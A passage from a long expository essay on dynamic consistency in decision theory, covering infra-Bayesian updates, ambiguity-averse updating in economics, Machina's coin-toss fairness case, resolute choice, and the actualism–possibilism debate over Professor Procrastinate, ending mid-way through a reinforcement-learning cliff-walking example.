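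| On seeing the box empty | On seeing the box full | True payoff | Worst case in the encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| take one | take one | $1,000,000 | 0 |
| take one | take both | 0 | 0 |
| take both | take one | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| take both | take both | $1,000 | $1,000 |

In the encoding, the agent expects an empty box whatever its policy is. It therefore takes both boxes when it sees an empty one, and is indifferent about what to do if it sees a full one. If it chooses to take both every time, it gets $1,000 instead of $1 million.

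Kosoy and Appel call the condition that fails here pseudocausality. In Gelb's version, a problem is pseudocausal if it has a best policy P such that any policy Q that agrees with P in every situation that can arise under Q is also a best policy. With the transparent boxes, an agent that always takes both only ever sees an empty box. It then acts just as an agent with the policy in the third row would, but it earns $999,000 less. Gelb states a theorem that if an agent repeatedly faces a pseudocausal problem, policies that are optimal in the encoding become optimal in the original problem as the agent gives more weight to later rounds.

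A perfect predictor alone does not cause this failure. The method handles problems in which the agent makes a bad situation worse to avoid being in it, as when it refuses a blackmailer, because if the predictor wrongly expects it to pay, the letter arrives and the agent can refuse. The method has trouble when the agent makes a good situation worse to reach it, as when it leaves $1,000 beside a full box, because if the predictor wrongly expects it to take the $1,000, the agent never sees the full box.

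The encoding works in the long run if the predictor is slightly noisy, for example if it fills the box with probability 0.01 even when it expects the agent to take both boxes. In a single round, a false prediction is still the worst case, and the agent remains indifferent about what to do with the full box. Over many rounds, an agent that would take one box has repeated chances to contradict the false prediction. The probability that it never does so is 0.37 after 100 rounds and 0.00004 after 1,000. Only histories without a contradiction count, so the worst case becomes one in which the predictor is mostly right, and leaving the $1,000 becomes the best policy.

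With an infinite reward for contradicting a prediction, any positive chance of doing so is enough to rule out a false prediction, even in one round. A finite reward is easier to handle mathematically, but the chance then has to be large enough to matter. In Parfit's Hitchhiker with a driver who is 99 per cent accurate, reducing Nirvana to a utility of 1 lowers the score of paying from 0.396 to 0.01, against 0.005 for refusing. Kosoy and Appel also include perfect predictors by treating the impossible situation as having an infinitely small chance of occurring, which still rules out the false prediction if Nirvana is infinitely good.

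The agent can avoid all these devices by working directly with a rule that gives, for each policy, the set of probability distributions over histories that might result. If each policy has only one such distribution, the infra-Bayesian agent chooses the same policy as UDT1.1. If the agent is unsure which of several policy-dependent environments it is in, it chooses the policy whose worst case across those environments is best. Kosoy and Appel prove this on the condition that changes to the policy in the distant future have only a small effect on what happens now. A predictor who fills a box if the agent will take one box for the next 100 rounds meets the condition, but one who requires the agent to do so forever does not. They also assume that the agent remembers its past, so their theory did not yet cover the absent-minded driver. The direct approach is harder to use in practice, because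 algorithms that learn from experience work much better with environments that respond to one action at a time.

### How economists update sets of probabilities

Economists encountered the problem of the missing b long before infra-Bayesianism. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, illustrate it with a version of a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Somebody draws a ball, and the agent bets on black or on red for a prize of 1. In one version of the game a yellow ball pays nothing, and in another it pays 1 whichever bet the agent made.

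Hanany and Klibanoff's agent considers every probability of red between 1/4 and 5/12, with black fixed at 1/3 and yellow making up the rest. Its worst cases are as follows.

| | Bet on black | Bet on red |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow pays 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Yellow pays 1 | 7/12 | 2/3 |

The agent prefers black when yellow pays nothing and red when yellow pays 1. Many people have the same preferences, because they know the exact chances of winning these bets.

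Now suppose the agent learns, before betting, that the ball is not yellow. The obvious procedure is to apply Bayes' rule to every probability distribution in the set, which economists call full Bayesian updating. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* gives axioms for it. The probability of black then lies between 4/9 and 4/7, and the probability of red between 3/7 and 5/9, so black has the better worst case. The agent bets on black in both versions, although it had planned to bet on red in the version where yellow paid 1.

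The infra-Bayesian update avoids the reversal. When yellow pays 1, b is the probability of yellow, which rises as the probability of red falls. Betting on red therefore scores 2/3 under every distribution, while betting on black scores 7/12 in the worst case, so the agent bets on red. When yellow pays nothing, b is 0 and the agent bets on black. As in the two-bet example, a payoff in a branch that did not happen protects the agent against one of its possible environments.

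Hanany and Klibanoff get the same choices using ordinary sets of probabilities, without b, and applying Bayes' rule to only some members of the original set. The agent keeps distributions under which black is at least as likely as red when yellow pays nothing, and those under which red is at least as likely as black when yellow pays 1. In the two-bet example, an agent at L that would bet at R has to discard every distribution that gives environment 1 a probability below 0.4.

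In the urn game, a single distribution with black and red equally likely would work for both versions. Hanany and Klibanoff show that this is a coincidence by adding a third option, which pays 19/36 if the ball is either black or red. To stick to its original plans, the agent must now give black a probability of at least 19/36 when yellow pays nothing and at most 17/36 when yellow pays 1, so no single updated belief fits both versions. The probabilities the agent should act on after the observation therefore depend on what it would have received if the observation had been different.

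Hanany and Klibanoff describe their rules as the first to combine dynamic consistency with Ellsberg's preferences for every observation that has positive probability under all the distributions. Kosoy, however, has credited the correct update rule to a 1993 article by Gilboa and Schmeidler, which Hanany and Klibanoff cite as a source of inconsistent updating. The article contains more than one idea. Gilboa and Schmeidler's general method compares two actions after an observation by assigning both the same outcomes in the branches that did not happen, and then checking which complete plan the agent preferred beforehand. If those outcomes are the ones the agent's own policy would have produced, the method ranks actions exactly as the infra-Bayesian update does.

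Hanany and Klibanoff object to another rule from the article, maximum-likelihood updating, in which the agent keeps only the distributions that gave the observation the highest probability. For some kinds of belief, Gilboa and Schmeidler obtain this rule from their general method by assuming the best possible outcome in every branch that did not happen, regardless of the agent's real policy. In the two-bet example, both environments give L a probability of 1/2, so the agent keeps both, ignores what it would have done at R, and plays safe. Kosoy's claim about the general method and Hanany and Klibanoff's objection to maximum-likelihood updating are both correct.

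### Beliefs that let the agent ignore other branches

An agent can also avoid inconsistency by restricting the beliefs it starts with. In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider did this by requiring the set of distributions to be "rectangular", which means that if the set allows some behaviour after L and some behaviour after R, it also allows their combination.

The set in the two-bet example is not rectangular. It allows the bet at L to fail and the bet at R to fail, but never both. To make it rectangular, one has to add an environment in which both bets pay 0 and another in which both pay 1. The worst case for every policy is now the environment in which both bets fail, so

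V = 0.4 − 0.2x − 0.2y.

The agent should now play safe at L regardless of what it would do at R, and it reaches the same answer if it ignores R altogether. It is dynamically consistent without using b. But the most it can now guarantee is 0.4, because it no longer uses its knowledge that exactly one of the bets would pay. If it never had that knowledge, it loses nothing by the change.

Hanany and Klibanoff object that this approach rules out the behaviour the theory of ambiguity was meant to explain. In the urn game, once the agent knows the ball is not yellow, the two versions offer identical bets. An agent that considers only what can still happen has to choose the same colour in both, so it cannot have Ellsberg's preferences.

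Galanis (2019), in *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs*, states that, in general, preferences sensitive to ambiguity must violate either dynamic consistency or consequentialism, the principle that a choice after an observation should depend only on what can still happen. Epstein and Schneider keep both principles but apply them only to a limited set of observations. Gul and Pesendorfer (2018), in *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy*, keep consequentialism in a new theory of updating, and accept that an agent may care about when it learns something as well as what it learns. The infra-Bayesian update gives up consequentialism, and whether that is right depends on whether unrealised branches should count.

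Restricting the beliefs makes planning easier. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes decision processes in which each state and action has its own set of possible transition probabilities, and the worst case can differ at every step. For a problem with a fixed number of steps, it gives an algorithm that finds a best policy in which each action depends only on the current state and the time.

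Separating the branches may leave the agent unable to learn. Aryal and colleagues gave an agent two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism chooses both probabilities afresh in every round. The agent always plays the second machine, since that guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It does so even if the first machine has paid out more often for a long time, because nothing in its beliefs connects one round to the next. They defend this behaviour by arguing that an adversary could have made the first machine look attractive on purpose.

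### From the update rule to working agents

Aryal and colleagues were the first to implement the update in a learning agent. A belief can contain infinitely many affine measures, but the agent stores only the corners of the set they form, because the lowest value always occurs at a corner. The update is linear, so it creates no new corners, and the agent can update each corner separately. When the set contained a single measure, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent on four pairs of slot machines with fixed probabilities.

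In another test, the agent can learn something. One machine pays out with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, playing the better machine also carries a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to the two arrangements of the machines, but not to whether the world is risky or safe. The table shows each agent's median regret, which is how far it fell short of a player who knew everything. The Bayesian agents in the table always take the action that looks best.

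| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the large losses of a Bayesian with a bad prior, but it does much worse than a Bayesian with a good prior in safe worlds. A consistent update cannot narrow that gap, because it preserves the judgement the agent made at the start. If the original set was too pessimistic, the updated agent will be too pessimistic in the same way.

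These tests provide little evidence about entangled choices. In all of them, the agent faces the same decision in every round, with no observation such as L or R to distinguish one situation from another. The tests with predictors, on Newcomb's problem, Death in Damascus and a coordination game, involve no updating, because the agent knows the whole problem from the start. Aryal and colleagues leave multi-step decisions to future work.

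Diffractor and Kosoy now recommend *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* in place of their own introduction, but it doesn't cover the update, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the fifth part. It instead compares whole policies by how much they lose over many rounds. Kosoy now thinks that good learning algorithms matter more in practice than a good update rule. But the two are connected, because the standard guarantees for a learning algorithm concern its performance as evaluated using the prior. An algorithm that drops b can depart from the policy that those guarantees describe.

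## A parent with one treat and two children

An infra-Bayesian agent keeps a record of branches that did not happen so that it sticks to its plan. The question of whether such branches should count at all is older, and it arises even without predictors or unknown probabilities. *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) raises it with a story about a mother who has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would be equally happy for either child to have the treat, but she would rather toss a fair coin than pick one of them. She announces that Abigail will get it on heads and Benjamin on tails. The coin lands heads. Benjamin reminds her that she prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat outright, and asks her to toss again.

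### A second toss

The following model is an added illustration, not Machina's. Let x be Abigail's chance of getting the treat after heads, and y her chance after tails. Her overall chance is m = (x + y)/2. Suppose the mother values a policy at

V = 1 − (2m − 1)² = 1 − (x + y − 1)²,

which is 1 when the children have equal chances and 0 when one of them is certain to win. The gain from raising x is 2(1 − x − y), so the best x is 1 − y, and likewise the best y is 1 − x. The dependence is mutual.

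| After heads | After tails | Abigail's overall chance | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abigail | Benjamin | 1/2 | 1 |
| toss again | toss again | 1/2 | 1 |
| toss again | Benjamin | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Abigail | Abigail | 1 | 0 |

If the mother considers only what can still happen after heads, she treats x as Abigail's whole chance, so the best x is 1/2 and she tosses again. But after the second toss she is in the same position as after the first, so she keeps tossing and nobody ever gets the treat. If she tosses again only when Benjamin loses, each extra toss halves Abigail's chance, and V falls to 3/4 after one extra toss and 7/16 after two. One reason to refuse a second toss, given by Bradley and Stefánsson in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, is that it would raise the loser's overall chance to three-quarters.

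In the day-and-night version of the Surprise Game, V also depends only on the sum of two probabilities, because the monster responds to that sum. In the mother's case, nothing responds to her policy, and the coin lands heads half the time whatever she intends. She also remembers everything. Her choices depend on each other only because she cares about how she divides the chances between her children.

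### The case for ignoring other branches

Economists use "consequentialism" to mean considering only what can still happen, and this principle would rule out such preferences. The economist Peter Hammond defends the principle, which is also called separability. Under it, an agent must make the same choice at a decision point regardless of the larger tree that contains it.

Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, set out what follows from Hammond's principle. Suppose an agent prefers gamble p to gamble q, but gets to choose between them only with probability a and otherwise receives r. By Hammond's principle, it still chooses p if given the choice. If it also never departs from the plan it thought best at the start, it must have preferred "p with probability a, otherwise r" to "q with probability a, otherwise r". This is the independence axiom, the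 core assumption of expected utility theory. Together with a mild continuity condition, it implies that the agent maximises the expected value of some utility function over final outcomes. In later work, Hammond links the same axiom to a condition on preferences called prerationality.

The mother violates the axiom. She doesn't mind which child has the treat, so the axiom implies that she shouldn't mind if Abigail gets it instead of Benjamin on tails. She does mind, because Abigail would then get the treat whichever way the coin lands, and the mother prefers a fair toss.

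Hammond's principle makes decisions much easier because an agent that follows it can work backwards from the last choices in a decision tree and ignore everything that might have happened but didn't. Without it, a decision today could depend on every risk the agent has ever run. Machina suggests that risks from long ago may have too little influence to matter.

A second argument is that violating the standard axioms leaves an agent open to exploitation. If the mother would pay a penny for each toss, Benjamin could sell her tosses forever. *Do Dynamic-Choice "Exploitation" Arguments Justify the Standard Rationality Axioms of Decision Theory?*, a thesis on such arguments, credits McClennen with identifying two premises behind them: separability itself, and the claim that a plan is worth the same as the single gamble it amounts to. Benjamin's scheme relies on separability, because a mother who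 remembers the first toss buys at most one, and he can keep selling only if she forgets it each time.

An agent that maximises expected utility, remembers everything and meets no predictor loses nothing by following Hammond's principle, because V is then a sum with a separate part for each branch. With a predictor, as in the counterfactual mugging, an updateless agent has to reject the principle, as the mother does, but for a different reason. The agent's policy of paying on tails affects what happens on heads, whereas nothing the mother does after heads affects what would have happened after tails.

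### Risks already borne

Machina objects that arguments from Hammond's principle are circular, since someone whose preferences aren't separable before the toss has no reason to make them separable afterwards. In a passage that Gul and Lantto quote, he says that a risk the agent has run is "gone in the sense of having been consumed" but still relevant. Benjamin has used up his 50% chance of getting the treat. Trautmann and Wakker (2010), in *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency*, apply the idea to the loser, who may accept getting none of a pie because she had an equal chance of getting all of it.

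On this view, the mother should choose a plan before the toss and stick to it. McClennen calls this resolute choice. He argues that the conditions behind the independence axiom are individually plausible but can conflict, and that weakening them to avoid the conflict undermines the usual case for expected utility. Wakker (1997), in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, describes a procedure for resolute choice that matches UDT1.1, except that V need not be an expected utility.

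A mother who doubts that she will stick to her plan could instead plan around her own later choices. Bradley and Stefánsson add a third child to show how this can keep her from the option she prefers. Suppose she can give the third child the whole treat, or toss a coin between the other two and lose a crumb of it. If the crumb is small enough, she prefers to toss, because two children then have a chance. But once the coin has landed, those chances are gone, and if she ignores them she does best to give the third child a whole treat. Because she foresees this, she gives the third child the treat without tossing the coin.

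Bradley and Stefánsson consider this too pessimistic, because people use coins to treat each other fairly all the time. They propose that chances have value in themselves, and that a 50% chance of a treat is worth more than half a treat. A mother who went back on the toss would destroy a benefit she had already given. She therefore has a reason to keep to her plan after the coin has landed, and can do so without acting against her preferences. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) similarly argues that if an agent values certain chances as ends, its behaviour in sequences of choices cannot prove it irrational.

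Bradley and Stefánsson don't extend this defence to gambles for money. Someone who dislikes risk can still remove whatever risk remains, regardless of past risks. For such cases they prefer to give up the assumption that a plan is worth the same as the single gamble it amounts to. They cite Hill (2020), who argues that economists have formalised dynamic consistency wrongly, and that a better version does not conflict with preferences outside expected utility theory. Bradley and Stefánsson explain that an agent that will learn something before it chooses is in a different position from one that must choose at once.

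### The same dependence with money

Gul and Lantto also doubt that the mother's case has much to do with rational choice under uncertainty, because it depends on fairness and an indivisible prize. They describe a test for whether an agent can settle its choices separately. Suppose two plans for getting to work are tied for best. One is to drive in rain and cycle in sunshine, and the other is to take the bus in rain and walk in sunshine. If the choices are separate, driving in rain and walking in sunshine must be just as good. The mother fails this test because "Abigail on heads, Benjamin on tails" and the reverse are both best, but combining half of each can give "Abigail on both", her worst policy.

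One of Wakker's examples has the same kind of dependence. A fair coin sends an agent to one of two decision points, and at each it can take either $40 or a one-half chance of $100. Wakker values the policies with a formula that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman fitted to people's choices. The formula weights a one-half chance of winning at only about 0.42 but weights certainty at 1, so an agent will give up a good deal of expected money to remove the last of the risk.

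| First decision point | Second decision point | Value |
|---|---|---|
| gamble | gamble | 24.2 |
| gamble | $40 | 23.9 |
| $40 | gamble | 23.9 |
| $40 | $40 | 25.7 |

Taking $40 at one decision point is worthwhile only if the agent would also take it at the other, because the policy is free of risk only if the agent takes $40 at both. "Always gamble" is a local optimum, like "always $10" in the coin game.

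Wakker then adds a gamble on $112 at the first point. The best plan is now to take that gamble at the first point and the $100 gamble at the second, for a value of 26.0. An agent that considers each point alone takes the $112 gamble at the first point and $40 at the second. That policy has a value of 25.6, which is less than the value of taking $40 at both.

The new gamble also raises the question of how the agent should rank the two original options at the first point. Economists usually hold the rest of the best plan fixed, which Wakker calls "committed updating". Under that plan the agent gambles at the second point, so the $100 gamble (24.2) ranks above $40 (23.9). Wakker prefers "strategic updating", which gives each action the value of the best policy that contains it. This ranks $40 higher, because the agent could take $40 at both points and get 25.7. Wakker objects that committed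 updating makes the ranking of two options depend on whether a third is available. But if the agent discovers only on arrival that the $112 gamble is missing, Wakker agrees that it is reasonable for the agent to hold its choice at the other point fixed, since it would have gambled there.

Strategic updating scores whole policies, as UDT1.1 does, while committed updating resembles UDT1.0 with a correct belief about the agent's other choices. Each has a weakness in the mother's case. Under committed updating, her reason for giving Abigail the treat depends on which of several equally good plans she happened to adopt. Under strategic updating, giving it to Abigail, giving it to Benjamin and tossing again are all worth 1 after heads, because each belongs to some best policy. If she breaks the tie alphabetically after both heads and tails, Abigail always gets the treat and V is 0. Like Dai's copies,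 the mother needs to break ties between policies, which she does with her announcement before the toss.

Someone who accepts resolute choice has to accept that it matters what one would have done in a situation that never arose. Wakker grants that some readers will find it strange to defend a choice by citing such facts, but this is an objection to resolute choice itself.

### What people do after the draw

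Many people do roughly what Benjamin asks. In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020) had subjects divide lottery tickets between two recipients. As they describe the task, one recipient already holds ten red tickets, and the subject divides ten blue ones. The most common pattern was to give all the blue tickets to the other recipient, then divide them equally after learning that the winning ticket was blue. This gives the holder of the red tickets a 75 per cent chance of winning overall. In the mother's model, this policy is worth 3/4, although a policy worth 1 was available.

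To test whether these subjects had failed to carry out a plan they still believed in, Andreoni and colleagues asked subjects to specify in advance what should happen if a blue ticket won. Many still asked for an equal division. When subjects could commit themselves to their first allocation, about 40 per cent strictly preferred to do so and about 30 per cent preferred to stay flexible, but those who tended to switch were overrepresented among those who preferred flexibility. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is a simple rule of treating people equally whenever one has to choose, regardless of the overall chances that result. The mother's V doesn't describe such people, because they are content with a plan that V ranks below another. Their behaviour weakens any appeal to common intuition in support of resolute choice, though it doesn't prove that the mother should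 toss again.

### "After a fair toss" as a different outcome

Another answer is that the mother maximises expected utility throughout. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her" are different outcomes, and the mother may prefer the first. Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, observes that people who present such cases as counterexamples generally assume that utility depends only on material goods. If the first outcome has utility 1 and the second 0, tossing is worth 1 and picking is worth 0. After heads, giving Abigail the treat is still worth 1, so the mother gains nothing by tossing again. Redescribing the outcomes also works for attitudes to risk. *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) does this so that agents who follow Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted choice count as maximising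 expected utility.

The mother's two choices still depend on each other. If the coin lands heads and Abigail gets the treat, the toss was fair only if Benjamin would have got it on tails. The mother therefore has to know y to know which outcome she is bringing about after heads. She can infer y from her announcement only if she would have kept her word. In the model, the description of each outcome must include m, with a utility of 1 − (2m − 1)² whichever child wins. V is then an ordinary expected utility, but its formula is unchanged and still includes the cross term.

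Redescription also has a drawback. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) examines it through the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain prize to a gamble that offers a chance of a much larger one but adds a 1 per cent risk of nothing. Yet they accept the same extra risk when they would probably win nothing anyway. This pattern violates expected utility theory, unless "nothing" in the first case is redescribed as "nothing, with regret". Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that then "no longer is zero the same as zero". If one can always relabel outcomes, no behaviour can violate the theory, so the theory no longer gives guidance.

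Philosophers have proposed limits on relabelling. John Broome would distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Another proposal would distinguish them only if the agent actually prefers one. Baccelli and Mongin think the second proposal is better, because the first can credit agents with reasons they don't have. The mother meets both conditions, since fairness is sensible to care about and she does care about it.

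Their deeper objection is that redescription usually saves an axiom only by leaving it nothing to apply to. This is true of the mother too. The independence axiom compares a gamble with its parts, but nobody can give Abigail "the treat after a fair toss" for certain, because a toss she is certain to win isn't fair. Baccelli and Mongin ask for a redescription that can be developed into a proper theory and implies the puzzling preference. The formula with m implies the mother's preference, but only by putting the whole policy into every outcome, which gives up the separation between branches that made expected utility convenient.

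When there is a predictor, V is usually already an expected utility, so the outcomes don't need to be redescribed to make it one. In the traveller's case, the minibus comes on rainy mornings only for people who would also ride on dry ones. If riding in the rain has utility r and waiting in vain has utility s, the cross term is 0.3(r − s)xy, which was 1.5xy with r = 6 and s = 1. Describing the outcomes in more detail may change r and s, but the cross term disappears only if the traveller doesn't care whether the minibus comes.

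Counting a feeling such as shame as part of an outcome can change what an agent does, but the best action still depends on behaviour elsewhere. If refusing Omega's request for $10 feels shameful enough, an agent that considers only the tails branch will pay. But it will also pay when No-mega, who rewards people who would have refused, is common enough to make refusing the more profitable policy.

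## A safe option against an opportunity that is hard to exploit

The mother can probably trust herself to honour the toss. People often can't rely on their later selves in this way, so the best choice now may depend on how well they will act later. Diffractor mentions a simple case in which an agent can take either a safe option or an opportunity that is hard to exploit. The better choice depends on how sure the agent is that it will exploit the opportunity.

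Suppose the safe option is worth 0.5, and the opportunity is worth 1 if the agent handles it well and 0 if it doesn't. Let x be the probability that the agent takes the opportunity, and y the probability that it then handles it well. The policy is worth

V = 0.5(1 − x) + xy = 0.5 − 0.5x + xy.

The gain from raising x is y − 0.5, so the agent should take the opportunity only if its chance of handling it well is above 1/2. The gain from raising y is x, which is never negative, so y = 1 is optimal for every x and the dependence is one-way. An agent that can simply choose to handle the opportunity well should plan to do so and take it. But if y measures skill or willpower instead of a free choice, the agent has to estimate it, much as it would estimate the chance of rain.

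If an agent overrates itself and takes the opportunity when y is really 0.4, it gets 0.4 instead of 0.5. If it underrates itself and plays safe when y is really 0.9, it gets 0.5 instead of 0.9. Underconfidence is also harder to correct, because an agent that never takes the opportunity doesn't find out how it would have done.

### Practising first

Now suppose the agent can rehearse at a cost of 0.1, which raises its chance of handling the opportunity well from 0.4 to 0.9. If r is the probability that it rehearses,

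V = 0.5 − 0.1x − 0.1r + 0.5xr.

| Rehearse? | Option | Value |
|---|---|---|
| no | safe | 0.5 |
| yes | safe | 0.4 |
| no | opportunity | 0.4 |
| yes | opportunity | 0.8 |

Taking the opportunity is better only if r is above 0.2, and rehearsing is better only if x is above 0.2, so each choice now depends on the other. "Safe, unrehearsed" is a local optimum. Rehearsing without taking the opportunity lowers V by 0.1, as does taking it unrehearsed. Raising both probabilities from zero by the same small amount doesn't help either. If both rise by t, V changes by 0.5t² − 0.2t, which is negative until t reaches 0.4.

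If rehearsal comes before the choice and the agent will remember it, the agent can avoid the trap by working backwards. After a rehearsal, the opportunity is worth 0.9 and the safe option 0.5, so the agent would take the opportunity. Rehearsing is therefore worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An agent can get stuck with the safe option if it treats its other choice as fixed when making each one. For example, someone might turn down every invitation to speak in public because they never practise, and never practise because they turn down every invitation.

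The trap also depends on the agent's chance of succeeding without rehearsal. If that chance were 0.6, taking the opportunity would be best whether or not the agent rehearsed. The agent could decide to take it first, and would then find rehearsal worthwhile.

### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers have debated cases with the same structure since the 1970s. Their standard example is Professor Procrastinate, which Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made famous in 1986. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the original version to Holly Smith, who published it in 1978 under the name Holly Goldman.

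In Jackson and Pargetter's version, an editor invites Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. The second best is that he declines and somebody else writes a weaker one. The worst is that he accepts and doesn't write it, because then the book gets no review. He could write the review, but if he accepted he would keep putting it off. Should he accept?

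PhilPapers' *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* gives the general pattern, in which doing something well is best, not doing it is second best, doing it badly is worst, and the person would in fact do it badly. If the three outcomes are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, x is the probability of accepting, and y is the probability of writing, then Procrastinate's problem has the same formula as the choice between the safe option and the opportunity.

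Actualists hold that he should decline, because declining would actually turn out better than accepting. Possibilists hold that he should accept, because accepting is part of the best series of acts he can perform over his life. In the formula, an actualist sets y to 0, the value it will really have, and finds that accepting loses 0.5. A possibilist sets y to 1, the best value it could have, and finds that accepting gains 0.5.

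Both sides can agree that Procrastinate is able to write the review. They disagree about whether "accept and write" counts as one of his options when he answers the editor. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes Jackson and Pargetter's distinction between evaluating options and selecting which options to evaluate, and treats disputes about the two as separate.

### Objections to both views

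If Procrastinate follows the possibilist's advice and accepts, he brings about the worst outcome. Here that only means a book goes without a review, but possibilists would give the same advice however terrible the consequences of not writing would be. A friend who knew him well would surely tell him to decline. Possibilists reply that he has an unconditional duty to accept and write, and a conditional duty to decline if he isn't going to write. They add that good advice can be false. Fred Feldman gives the example of a contrary child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right.

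Christopher Woodard applies the problem to prudence instead of morality. Smith is afraid of flying. It would be best for her to buy a plane ticket and board the plane, and she could do both, but if she bought the ticket, she wouldn't board. Woodard finds it hard to believe that this fact is irrelevant to whether she should buy it. Michael Zimmerman replies that what matters in both kinds of case is what the agent can control, and Smith can control whether she boards. His view therefore implies that she should buy the ticket, even though she would then waste the fare.

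Actualism, on the other hand, seems to excuse people too easily. Procrastinate escapes a duty to help merely because he is unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more extreme case, in which a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, though he could kill nobody on either day. Actualism implies that he should kill one person today, because fewer people would die given what he would otherwise do tomorrow.

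Possibilism can also excuse bad character. Apathetic Andy could play video games tonight and give money to charity tomorrow, or he could read the philosopher Peter Singer tonight and give the money tomorrow. The two options are equally good, so possibilism permits the games. But Andy will give the money only if he reads Singer first, so actualism requires him to read.

A simple form of actualism also gives Procrastinate two duties that he cannot fulfil together. He ought to decline, since he wouldn't write if he accepted, but he also ought to accept and write, since that is better than declining. Jackson and Pargetter accept both duties. They point out that the duty to decline depends on the fact that he wouldn't write. If he did accept and write, he would never have had that duty, and he would have done everything he ought to do.

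*Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) argues that this defence fails in cases involving probabilities. Suppose Procrastinate has a 5 per cent chance of writing if he accepts. Accepting then has an expected value of 0.05, against 0.5 for declining. Even if he accepts and happens to write, he still ought to have declined, because he was very unlikely to write. The post concludes that his only duty is to decline, though it would be good if he broke that duty and wrote the review. It argues that a person can perform only one act at a time in response to reasons, not a whole sequence.

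This verdict is right if nothing Procrastinate decides now will affect whether he writes, but it is less convincing if he could make himself write by firmly deciding, when he accepts, that he will.

### Which later acts to hold fixed

Smith showed in 1978 that the same difficulty arises between two simultaneous acts. Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck. Her best option is neither to change lanes nor to accelerate. Doing both is second best, and changing lanes without accelerating is third. Accelerating without changing lanes is worst, because she would hit the truck.

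With values of 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0 for these outcomes, x as the probability of changing lanes and y as the probability of accelerating,

V = 1 − 0.6x − y + 1.2xy.

Suppose Jones is going to change lanes without accelerating. Given that she won't accelerate, she should stay in her lane, and given that she will change lanes, she should accelerate. If she follows both pieces of advice, she accelerates without changing lanes and hits the truck. Dai's copies fail in a similar way.

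Smith concluded that one should never hold fixed what the agent is freely doing at the same moment, so Jones should compare all four combinations and choose the best. For later acts, Smith counted a sequence as an option only if wanting to now would lead the agent to carry it out. Procrastinate should therefore accept if he would write the review after resolving today to do so, and decline if no resolution he could make today would have any effect.

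Later philosophers developed this idea into a view called securitism, which holds fixed only what the agent cannot now secure. In Douglas Portmore's version, the agent ranks whole courses of action that it could secure by forming suitable intentions and attitudes, and an act is permissible if it belongs to a permissible course. This resembles UDT1.1, except that Portmore's agent leaves out courses that it would not follow through on.

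Jacob Ross objects that securitism, Portmore's theory, can require an act and later forbid it. In his example, Sally has an excellent character, but kidnappers are going to corrupt her. No intention she can form today will ensure that she kills nobody in five years, but she can ensure that she kills one person rather than two. Securitism therefore requires her, as of today, to kill one person in five years. When the time comes, she will still be able to refrain, and securitism will require her to kill nobody. Ross proposes that at every moment an agent ought to do the best it can at that moment, holding fixed only what isn't up to it then. A securitist can answer that Sally should treat the parts of her future she can't secure as she would another person's behaviour. But her present and future selves still face conflicting requirements, which dynamic consistency rules out.

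Another proposal distinguishes two senses of "ought". In *Moral Obligations* (2016), Travis Timmerman and Yishai Cohen defend "hybridism", which keeps a possibilist standard for what is right and adds a practical standard for people who won't meet it. As Timmerman explains elsewhere, in the practical sense someone sometimes ought to do a wrong act now to stop themselves from doing a worse one later. In *Effective altruism's underspecification problem* (2019), Timmerman applies hybridism to people who want to do as much good as possible, arguing that they should judge what is right as possibilists but make their decisions as actualists.

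Hybridism explains why both answers to Procrastinate's question sound reasonable, and it agrees with actualism about what Procrastinate should tell the editor. Debate continues, and in *Probabilism* (2023), Cohen and Timmerman propose a further view, which allows that there may not yet be any fact about what a person would freely do.

### Walking along a cliff

Learning algorithms also differ in what they assume about an agent's later behaviour. A textbook experiment in reinforcement learning puts an agent on a grid with a start, a goal and a cliff between them. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. The shortest route runs along the cliff's edge.

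The agent is ε-greedy with ε = 0.1, so a tenth of the time it moves at random in one of four directions. Each step along the edge therefore carries a 2.5 per cent chance of falling, for an expected penalty of 2.5, which is more than the penalty for the step itself. A detour that adds four steps and avoids ten steps along the edge is worthwhile once ε is above about 0.016, even ignoring the time lost by starting again.

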